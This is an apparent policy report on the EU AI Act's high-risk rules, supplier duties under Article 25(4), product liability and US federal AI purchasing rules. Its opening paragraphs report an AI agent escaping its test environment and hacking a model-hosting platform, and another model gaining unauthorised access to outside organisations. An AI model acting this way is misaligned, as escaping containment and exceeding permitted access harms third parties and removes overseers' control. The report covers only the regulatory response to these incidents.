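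Two incidents from the summer have since received the most attention. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more detail, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

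By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The AI Office has limited means to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including their figures for training compute.

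It is also disputed whether the Act applies to the two incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent breaking out of a laboratory hardly fits that definition. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

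The Commission's case would be stronger if the models were already on the EU market. Its guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and say providers should assess systemic risk throughout its life. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to rely on a broader reading of "placing on the market". The guidelines count a model that a company uses only internally as placed on the market if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

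## When does a general-purpose tool or a component count as high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act reserves its main safety duties for *high-risk systems*. The provider of such a system must assess and reduce its risks, test it for its intended purpose, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. A system is high-risk if it affects the safety of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of the uses the Act lists. Training compute does not affect this classification, so a small program in a gas boiler can be high-risk while a far more capable writing assistant is not.

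### Two routes and two dates

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances. To count as high-risk, the AI system must be a *safety component* of the product or the product itself. The safety law must also require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. For example, the list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not a company's.

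The duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management.

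A type of system that is lawfully on the market before the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. If the integrator sold the police camera-search system in early 2027 and didn't change the design, it could have until that date to comply.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2, 2026. The Commission missed that date, and on May 19 it released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on July 23 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.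 Even the final guidelines will not be binding, though national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

### What makes a part a safety component

Under the amended Article 3(14), a part is a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure could endanger people or property. An AI system that monitors gas concentrations and shuts equipment down when they rise too high meets the first test. AI that a lift company uses only to time its doors efficiently meets the second if a malfunction could injure a passenger.

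These grounds require different evidence. The provider largely controls the first, because it writes the instructions and sales material that state the purpose. The second depends on how the product works and what happens when the AI goes wrong, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by calling the AI a comfort feature.

The legislators amended the definition because they thought the old one was unclear and risked classing too many systems as high-risk. They spelled out what a safety purpose is and added three paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under paragraph 1b, this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Paragraph 1c provides that AI in a product is not high-risk under Article 6(1)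 if the product needs third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as harmless radio interference.

The European Commission uses household gas appliances to illustrate how an AI system can count as a safety component because of what its failure could cause. A system that adjusts combustion to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. A system that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would leave the house cold or raise the heating bill.

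The draft guidelines quote the definition as it stood before July, but the gas example still applies. The combustion system optimises performance, so paragraph 1a alone might exclude it, but paragraph 1b includes it because carbon monoxide and fire endanger people.

The fit is less certain when only property is at risk. Suppose a fault in a boiler's efficiency software could flood an empty cellar but not hurt anyone. Both the draft and the amended definition count damage to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. The provider could argue that paragraph 1a excludes its software and that paragraph 1b does not reverse that exclusion. The final guidelines will need to settle this.

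The amendments also changed the rules behind the draft's example of a vision system that stops an industrial robot when a person comes near. The system can still be high-risk, but most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.

Under the Commission's draft, a safety component can be AI that a company sells separately from the finished product, as an add-on, a software update or a remote service. A firm that sells the combustion software to boiler manufacturers could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system. The component must itself be an AI system, so an ordinary temperature sensor does not qualify, even if its failure would be dangerous.

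The requirement for third-party assessment is complicated by safety laws that let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards in full. The Commission considers that AI in these products can still be high-risk, since a manufacturer's choice of procedure does not change the danger. Under the amended Act, manufacturers can still choose self-assessment, but only if they also follow standards or common specifications covering the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, and most of those standards do not exist yet.

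### Tools sold for any purpose

A system falls under Annex III if its intended purpose includes a listed use, even if a person makes the final decision. For example, a tool for ranking job applicants is covered even if a recruiter reads every application. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having it does not exempt a system.

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines covers tools with many possible uses, such as an office assistant, rather than one obvious purpose, such as ranking job applicants. If the provider presents a system as broadly usable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies particularly when the system is capable of those uses and the provider can reasonably foresee them. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the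 provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

Suppose a software company sells an assistant that drafts emails, summarises reports and answers questions about uploaded files. A personnel manager uploads 200 applications for a bookkeeping job and asks for the best ten. The assistant is now doing the work of CV-sorting software, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as an example of high-risk AI. Under paragraph 12, the software company's position depends on how it has described the product:

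- If it advertises help with any task in any department and sets no limits, it is the provider of a high-risk system, even before anyone uploads an application.
- If its terms forbid use in hiring but a video on its website shows a manager shortlisting candidates, the result is the same.
- If its instructions, contracts and advertising all rule out evaluating applicants, hiring is not part of the intended purpose. The employer may then become responsible.

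Without this approach, a company could sell the same ranking function as a specialist competitor but avoid the competitor's duties by describing its product vaguely.

The legal basis is weaker, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies and treats foreseeable misuse as something outside that purpose. A provider that never mentions hiring has not clearly specified it. The legislators also did not change this definition in July 2026, although the same amending law contains an explicit foreseeability test for a new ban on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and can apply to a provider that never intended such images if its system foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. A provider of an office assistant could argue that the legislators would have written a similar test for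 high-risk systems if they had wanted one. The Commission could reply that a company advertising help with every office task has specified hiring in general terms.

Complying would also be difficult for the provider of a tool with no limits on its use. Under the Act, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, providers must test a high-risk system against measures suited to its intended purpose and use data sufficiently representative for that purpose. A company can do this for ranking bookkeepers, but it could hardly do so for every listed use its assistant might serve, from marking exams to assessing asylum claims. Most providers would probably exclude the listed uses instead, as many might have done under the Council's abandoned position of December 2022. The draft at least requires them to make the exclusion consistent with their marketing.

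The law firm DLA Piper (2026) holds that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT defines its intended purpose by choosing the specific use, and may take on the provider's duties if that use is high-risk. This places responsibility on the party that knows about the bookkeeping job, but a small employer usually cannot examine the assistant's training data or correct a bias in its model. The view is also hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to the provider's intention. The two views lead to much the same result when the software company has clearly excluded hiring, but they conflict when it has set no limits, which is the case paragraph 12 was written to address.

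### Exceptions for minor tasks

A system intended for a listed use can still avoid high-risk status if it has only a minor role. Article 6(3) gives four exceptions, and a system needs to meet only one. They do not apply to safety components under Article 6(1). The European Commission interprets them narrowly, and its draft contains examples on both sides of each line:

| Exception | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
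|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
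| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on a particular claim |

In each row, the system that qualifies leaves the substance of the decision to a person. Adding a human check to a system that scores or recommends does not make it qualify.

None of the exceptions applies if the system *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. In the Commission's example, a system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions might qualify for the third exception, but not if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. A customs system that assesses the risk of a shipment from its contents and route does not profile anyone.

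The office assistant's list of the best ten bookkeepers would not qualify for an exception, because the assistant evaluates how well each applicant is likely to do the job. A tool that only converted the applications into a common format could use the first exception. It would lose that exception if it were part of a larger ranking system, because the draft treats several AI systems serving one listed use as a single system.

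Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must record their reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The July amendments shortened the registration form. A national authority can ask for the assessment and overrule it, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties for high-risk systems.

### When a customer becomes the provider

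An integrator that builds a new system around someone else's model is the provider of that system from the start. Article 25(1) deals with companies that take over a system already on the market. A distributor, deployer or other company becomes its provider if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
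3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that sells another company's applicant-ranking tool under its own brand falls under the first point, though the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract. The first point covers only systems that are already high-risk, so it does not apply to rebranding an ordinary office assistant.

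A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. Suppose an employer retrains an applicant-ranking tool on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and the tool learns to prefer men. The employer would probably become the provider, unless the seller had planned for such retraining and assessed its consequences, in which case the employer would probably remain a deployer.

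A company can become the provider of a high-risk system with almost no computing, for example by offering an existing assistant to schools for marking exams. The one-third compute threshold for companies that modify a model does not apply here.

It is less clear whether a customer changes a tool's intended purpose just by using it in a new way. The third point seems to apply to an employer that sets up the office assistant to rank every applicant, because the employer then has a regular hiring system. It may not apply to the personnel manager who uploaded one batch of applications, since the manager changed nothing in the software and may never do it again. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

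Once a customer takes over as provider, the original company stops being the provider of that specific system. It must normally give the new provider documentation and technical help, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion of hiring can therefore protect the assistant's seller twice, first from high-risk status and then from having to help the employer. The employer would have the duties of a provider without much of the information it needs to fulfil them. (Article 25(4) has separate rules on agreements with suppliers of parts.)

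### Bans on selling and bans on using

The camera-search system's classification can depend on the type of search. Annex III includes *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing biometric data, such as facial images, with a database. This entry covers matching a woman's face with a gallery of photographs, but not an officer's search for a woman in a green coat, because clothing is not biometric data. The Commission gives the similar example of a system that follows a person with a red scarf.

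The same face-matching module can also open an office door without being high-risk under this entry. The Commission excludes a system that scans faces to admit people to a restricted area, even if it compares each face with a database of everyone allowed in. If the module is a complete AI system, its maker's sales material can therefore strongly affect whether it is high-risk. Authorities would probably treat it as high-risk if the maker offered it for identifying anyone anywhere.

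Some biometric uses are illegal altogether. Article 5 has banned them since February 2025, but the bans do not all apply to the same people:

| Practice | Is selling the system banned? | Is using it banned? |
|---|---|---|
| Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage | Yes | Yes |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes | Yes |
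| Deducing traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from a person's biometric data | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Identifying people remotely in real time in public places for law enforcement | No | Yes, with exceptions |

The last ban applies only to use because the Act permits some police uses, and suppliers must be able to sell the equipment for them. The police may use it to search for missing people and certain victims, prevent serious and imminent threats, and find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally authorise it in advance. In urgent cases, the police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours.

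A company that sells live face recognition to a police force therefore does not breach this ban, even if the force later uses the system illegally. From December 2027 the company will instead have the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. The camera-search system works on recorded footage, so it is outside the ban, but it is still high-risk because it matches faces. The police could not avoid the ban by slightly delaying a live feed, because the Act's definition of real time includes short delays.

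The other bans are a greater concern for suppliers of parts, but they apply only to AI systems, so a maker of chips or ordinary cameras does not breach them. The maker of a software library that only measures the position of a person's eyes and mouth presumably does not breach them either. An integrator that uses those measurements to infer boredom and sells the result to schools breaches the ban on inferring emotions.

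If the supplier's own module already labels faces as bored or angry, whether it can be sold legally depends on its intended purpose. Selling it for classrooms is illegal, but selling it to film studios for studying test audiences is generally legal. The film version would still be high-risk because emotion recognition is another of the listed uses. A school that bought that version and used it on pupils would break the law.

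## What does a supplier owe when its component ends up in someone else's application?

The company that builds an AI system knows what the system is for but often knows little about how its parts work, while a supplier understands its own part but may not know what customers do with it. In the police camera-search system, the integrator knows that officers will compare faces from street footage with a gallery of photographs. The maker of the face-matching module knows which faces it used for training and how often the module makes mistakes in poor light. Estimating how often the system will name the wrong person requires knowing both.

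EU law places two main duties on component suppliers. The AI Act requires some of them to share information with integrators before a system goes on sale, and the new Product Liability Directive requires suppliers of defective components to compensate people who are harmed.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) of the AI Act applies when a third party supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its own duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* shows that the July 2026 amendments added AI models to the list by name. The agreements will matter mainly from December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin.

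Taken literally, the list includes things that are not AI, such as the servers and cameras in the police system. Their makers have none of a provider's duties, but they supply components of a high-risk system.

The Act leaves the details of the agreement to the two companies. It is more specific about what the original provider normally owes a customer that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one: technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Article 25(4) has no such list, so Schnurr proposes categories of information for several of the high-risk duties. Applied to the face-matching module, they might include:

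- what the maker designed the module to do, and which risks it found
- which groups of people are missing or rare in the training photographs
- how much accuracy drops when a face is blurred or badly lit
- what records the module keeps of each comparison
- news of updates, security flaws and serious errors that other customers have reported

The supplier could refuse a request unrelated to the integrator's duties under the Act. It is less clear when it could refuse in order to protect a trade secret. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. Recital 88 protects suppliers' secrets, but recitals are not binding. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could show the most sensitive material, such as details of a security weakness, to a regulator or an independent checker instead of the integrator. Using a regulator in this way would need new guidance,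 because the Act makes the supplier answerable to the integrator.

Suppliers that publish a tool, service, process or component under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement. The author of a free library for resizing images could hardly negotiate with every company that downloads it. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. Recital 101, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives providers of these models a particular responsibility because many other systems may depend on the models. Models are also harder to inspect, because nobody can learn from a file of weights what the training data contained or which safety tests the model failed, whereas a programmer can read a library's code to see what it does.

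### Documentation for every integrator

Providers of general-purpose models also have a duty to integrators whose systems are not high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must prepare documentation for any company that intends to build a system with the model, and keep it up to date. The documentation must give integrators a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and help them comply with the Act. At a minimum, Annex XII requires it to include details such as the tasks the model is meant for, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

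Regulators can obtain more information than integrators. The developer must keep a separate technical file on how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, but has to show it only to the AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. Integrators all get the same documentation, whether they use the model to draft holiday brochures or to rank job applicants. A company that ranks applicants will probably need further information, such as whether the model treats men's and women's applications differently, and would have to obtain it through an Article 25(4) agreement.

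An integrator that does not receive the documentation it is owed can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened in July, does not accept anonymous complaints. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but a small company may hesitate to report a developer on which its whole product depends. The channel covers only breaches of the rules for general-purpose AI models, so an integrator cannot use it against a supplier that refuses an Article 25(4) agreement.

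The rules for open-source models do not fit together well. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to write documentation for integrators, but Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems, contains no matching exemption. If a small company downloads such a model and builds a tool for marking exams, which is a high-risk use, the developer apparently needs a written agreement with a company it may never have heard of.

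### An agent that uses a search engine

Schnurr's June 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, tests Article 25(4) on three supply chains. In Scenario A, a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose assistant whose model comes from another supplier. In Scenario B, a cloud customer fine-tunes a model and connects it to data that keeps changing. Scenario C, an AI agent that uses outside services, is the hardest to reconcile with the law.

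Suppose an integrator sells an agent that shortlists job applicants. It licenses the agent from a platform company, which combined three smaller agents: one reads applications, the second checks employment histories, and the third writes the ranking. Each runs on a different developer's model. The second agent enters an applicant's name into a search engine and finds a news report about a fraud. The fraudster is another person with the same name, but the applicant drops off the shortlist.

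The search engine provided a service that a high-risk system used, so Article 25(4) seems to require a written agreement. But the two are connected only while the agent is running, and the request looks like any other to the search company. The open-source exemption does not help, because a free service does not necessarily have an open-source licence. If the integrator later investigates the mistake, it will probably have no access to the search company's records.

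Agreements with everyone involved might not have prevented the mistake either. The search results were accurate, and each model may have done its own task properly. The error came from combining them, and only the platform company or the integrator could have tested the combination.

Under a literal reading, the integrator would need five agreements, with the platform company, the three model developers and the search company. Schnurr recommends that information pass along existing contracts instead, so the integrator would ask the platform company, which would ask its own suppliers. A supplier would have duties under Article 25(4) only if it had a direct contract with the integrator concerning the high-risk system. The integrator would then need only the agreement with the platform company. However, Article 25(4) does not cover what the model developers owe the platform company. The developers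 would normally have to give the platform company the Article 53 documentation, but the platform company would have to secure any further help in its own contracts.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their marketing or behaviour showed they had accepted such uses. He recommends that agreements specify what happens if a supplier cannot or will not provide information, and that the AI Office publish guidance based on real supply chains. The Act already allows the Office to issue voluntary model contract terms.

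CERRE discloses that the series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and that corporate members, regulators and civil society groups discuss each draft. The paper presents the views as the author's own, but limiting suppliers' duties would benefit companies like Microsoft, which sells AI services to many integrators. The practical argument is sound, since a company cannot sign a contract with another it cannot identify. The legal argument is weaker, because Article 25(4) does not mention a direct contract. Schnurr relies partly on recital 88, which refers to inputs that the provider has "incorporated" into its system.

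His solution also leaves the integrator to deal with mistaken identity on its own. That may be fair in this case, because the integrator chose to sell an agent that searches for people by name. It could switch off those searches or have a recruiter confirm what the agent finds.

### Liability for defective components

The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a law from 1985. Under both, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful. The new directive expressly counts software as a product. According to its recitals, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

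A *component* under the directive can be physical or digital, or a connected service that the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data in a navigation system. The directive does not mention AI models separately, but a foundation model inside a product is probably a component, because software counts regardless of how the developer supplies it.

If a gas boiler explodes because of a fault in combustion software supplied by a specialist firm, an injured homeowner can claim the full amount from either the boiler manufacturer or the software firm. Whichever pays can then try to recover some or all of the money from the other. The homeowner does not have to show that the software firm knew which boiler would contain its product. The firm can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the boiler's design or in the manufacturer's instructions, for example by showing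 that the manufacturer put a temperature sensor in the wrong place.

No contract can remove the homeowner's right to claim, including directly against the software firm. But if that firm is small, the boiler manufacturer can agree in advance not to recover from it any compensation the manufacturer pays the homeowner. This makes it easier for a small supplier to work with a large manufacturer.

If a homeowner connects another company's heating app to the boiler, the boiler manufacturer does not become liable for the app merely because the boiler allowed the connection. The app's maker may be liable for it.

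The homeowner still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which can be difficult with AI. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. They must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage. The AI Act's high-risk requirements might count as such rules.

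The directive treats open-source software differently from the way the AI Act does. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer puts a volunteer's code into a boiler, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the code. A company that charges for open-source software is covered.

### Which countries are ready

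The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. A correction in May 2026 moved the cutoff one day earlier.

Every EU country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, and several seem likely to be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany has since passed its law and published it on October 27, but that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. In a country without a new law, an injured person generally cannot use the directive directly against a company, though courts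 must interpret existing national law to match it as far as they can.

### Duties before sale and claims after harm

The AI Act and the directive cover different harms. The directive provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. People cannot claim under it for discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss alone, though other laws may allow such claims.

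| What happens | High-risk duties under the AI Act | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in a boiler's combustion software causes an explosion that injures a family | Yes, from August 2028 | Yes |
| An applicant-ranking tool puts women lower on the list | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| A faulty update to a photo app destroys a family's only pictures | No | Yes, for the financial loss |
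| A wrong face match leads police to arrest an innocent person | Yes, from December 2027 | Only if the person also suffers covered harm, such as a diagnosed psychological injury |

Liability does not depend on a list of dangerous uses, so it applies to the photo app, which no legislator singled out. It also gives suppliers a reason to test components whose final use they cannot predict. But a claim comes too late to prevent the first injury, and liability does little when many people each suffer a small loss, because few of them will sue.

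The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to claim compensation for other harms from AI where national law allowed such claims. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October 2026 debate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Regulators can fine a company under the Act if its hiring tool discriminates, but the fine does not compensate the applicants.

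### How developers see their own responsibility

Rules on sharing information assume that somebody at the supplier thinks about how customers will use the component, but research suggests that often nobody does. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many did not think it was within their power, ability or responsibility to answer the questions in ethics guidelines. They often saw this work as a job for the next or previous person in the chain, or left it to colleagues with lower status.

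Software engineers deliberately build modules that others can reuse without knowing what is inside, which makes it easy for the engineers to treat the consequences of that reuse as someone else's concern. The 27 interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, and they took place before the AI Act became law. But the attitude is not simply an excuse, since an engineer who improves a face-matching module may have no way to find out that a police force uses it.

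A company can see its own suppliers and customers, but often not the companies beyond them. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call this limit an "accountability horizon" in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). Each company may then do its part reasonably well while nobody takes responsibility for the result.

Teichmann would assign duties partly by who controls a risk and who can foresee it. The division is fairly clear for the face-matching module. Its maker controls the training data and can foresee that some faces will be harder to match, while the police control which searches officers make. The recruitment example is more difficult, because the search company controls its engine's results but cannot foresee that an employer's agent will use them to reject someone.

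### Could broad duties drive suppliers away?

A supplier that finds its duties too heavy or too vague can refuse to serve high-risk customers. Schnurr warns that this would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine, where AI could do much good. A company that sells speech recognition to thousands of ordinary businesses might earn little from hospitals. If one hospital contract required it to document its training data, answer detailed questions and report incidents, it might exclude medical use. The hospital would then have fewer, and perhaps worse, products to choose from.

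The argument is plausible, but Schnurr offers no example of a supplier that has withdrawn for this reason. He also points out an incentive in the other direction, since providers of high-risk systems will prefer suppliers that help them comply. A speech-recognition company with good records could win hospital contracts over its competitors. This incentive is weaker for suppliers of leading foundation models, because integrators that need one have few to choose from.

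Much of the deterrent comes from uncertainty about what a customer may demand, which clearer limits could reduce. Schnurr suggests that the more a component affects the risks of the finished system, the more information the integrator should be able to request. The maker of the face-matching module would then have to answer detailed questions about the module's errors, while the server supplier might need to provide little more than a manual and notice of security updates.

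## When do government purchasing rules count AI inside a larger product?

A government can influence AI suppliers through what it buys and on what terms, but its officials first have to know whether a purchase includes AI. The main US federal purchasing rules exclude many ordinary products with AI features. Other federal rules require agencies and contractors to check whether a product contains parts from particular manufacturers. Since December 2025, federal officials have also written contract terms for the language model itself. Cities have their own rules, such as San Francisco's approval process for surveillance technology.

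### Two questions about embedded AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the general rules for federal agencies in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22. The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies have put out to bid since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them. It does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system.

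M-25-22 takes its definition of an AI system from the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law. The definition covers software and other tools whose main purpose is to research, develop or implement AI. It also covers a tool in which an AI capability "is integrated into another system", so a product can be an AI system even if AI is only one part of it. But it excludes any "common commercial product" with embedded AI, such as map navigation software or a word processor.

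To apply the exclusion, an agency asks two questions:

1. Is the product widely available to the public, or is it specialised or customised for the agency?
2. Does the product have substantial purposes or functions other than AI, or is AI a primary one?

The exclusion applies only if the product is widely available and has substantial non-AI functions. A standard word processor that corrects spelling and suggests the next few words meets both conditions. But if an agency uses a word processor mainly for its AI, for example to turn rough notes into finished reports, M-25-22 probably applies. A case-management tool that a supplier has customised for a benefits agency fails the first condition, even if its only AI feature sorts incoming letters by subject. A general chatbot is widely available but fails the second condition, because it does little without AI.

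The previous version, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), used the same questions and included one more example, a commercial word processor customised for an agency's needs, which it would probably have covered. M-25-22 dropped the example, but its first question still mentions customised products, so it probably covers such a word processor too.

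Neither version defines how much customisation is too much. Adding an agency's letterhead to a word processor hardly makes it a special product, but connecting it to the agency's personnel records might. The second question gets harder to answer as suppliers add AI to familiar software. An office suite with an assistant that drafts reports, analyses budgets and answers email still has many other functions, so it could remain excluded while the letter-sorting tool, which does far less with AI, is covered.

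How a supplier packages its product can also affect whether the rules count the AI in it. If an agency buys a writing assistant as a separate add-on, AI is plainly the purpose of the purchase. If the supplier includes the same assistant in the price of an office suite, the agency could treat the whole suite as a common commercial product.

The exclusion exists because of the work a covered purchase requires. Officials from several fields must review the purchase, and the agency must test the product as far as practicable. OMB also requires contract terms on privacy, data, monitoring and the cost of changing suppliers, and agencies must permanently forbid suppliers to train commercially available AI on non-public government data without consent. Few agencies could do all this for every phone and spelling checker. M-25-22 also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, such as a chatbot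 that a consultant chooses to use to check grammar.

### Duties that depend on use

A companion memorandum, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is the main basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, a person's civil rights, safety, or access to housing or employment. An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and ensure that people can intervene. Where appropriate, the agency must also give people affected by a decision a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

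Because M-25-21 looks at the decision and M-25-22 at the product, the two can give opposite answers:

| Product and use | Purchase covered by M-25-22? | High-impact under M-25-21? |
|---|---|---|
| A standard word processor corrects an official's spelling | No | No |
| An official refuses a disability claim mainly because the same word processor's assistant recommended it | No | Yes |
| A customised case-management tool sorts letters by subject | Yes | Probably not |
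| A customised case-management tool produces the score that decides a claim | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows a coverage gap in the purchasing rules. Under M-25-22, an agency that expects a high-impact use should require suppliers to provide enough information for an impact assessment. A standard word-processor contract may not include that requirement. The agency would then have to assess a feature that the supplier has no duty to explain, or forbid staff to use it for claims.

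OMB tells agencies to identify reasonably foreseeable uses before they buy, but that instruction is in M-25-22, so it does not apply to products that M-25-22 excludes. A similar problem arises under the EU AI Act when employers use AI office assistants to rank job applicants. The European Commission's draft guidelines would sometimes make the assistant's provider responsible for that use, whereas M-25-21 makes the agency responsible.

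### Parts from excluded manufacturers

Section 889 of the defence act for 2019 takes almost the opposite approach to embedded parts. It names five Chinese companies: Huawei and ZTE, which make telecommunications equipment, and Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, which make radios or cameras. For the last three, the ban covers equipment for public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure and other national security purposes.

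The first part of section 889, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying equipment, systems or services that use the named companies' products as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. Federal purchasing regulations define such a component as one "necessary for the proper function or performance" of the equipment, system or service. The component's price and share of the product do not matter. A $50 Hikvision camera can make it illegal for an agency to buy a million-dollar courthouse security system if the system needs that camera to work properly.

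The second part has applied since August 2020 and covers equipment that contractors themselves use. An agency may not contract with a company that uses the banned equipment as a substantial or essential component of any system, even if that system has nothing to do with the contract. A furniture maker whose office network depends on Huawei routers therefore cannot sell desks to the government without a waiver. The ban exempts equipment that can neither route user data nor make it visible, as well as some connections to other companies' networks.

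Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into what they use, but the regulations do not require an audit. Hikvision and Dahua have also made cameras that other companies sell under their own brands, so a contractor that checks only the label might not learn who made the camera.

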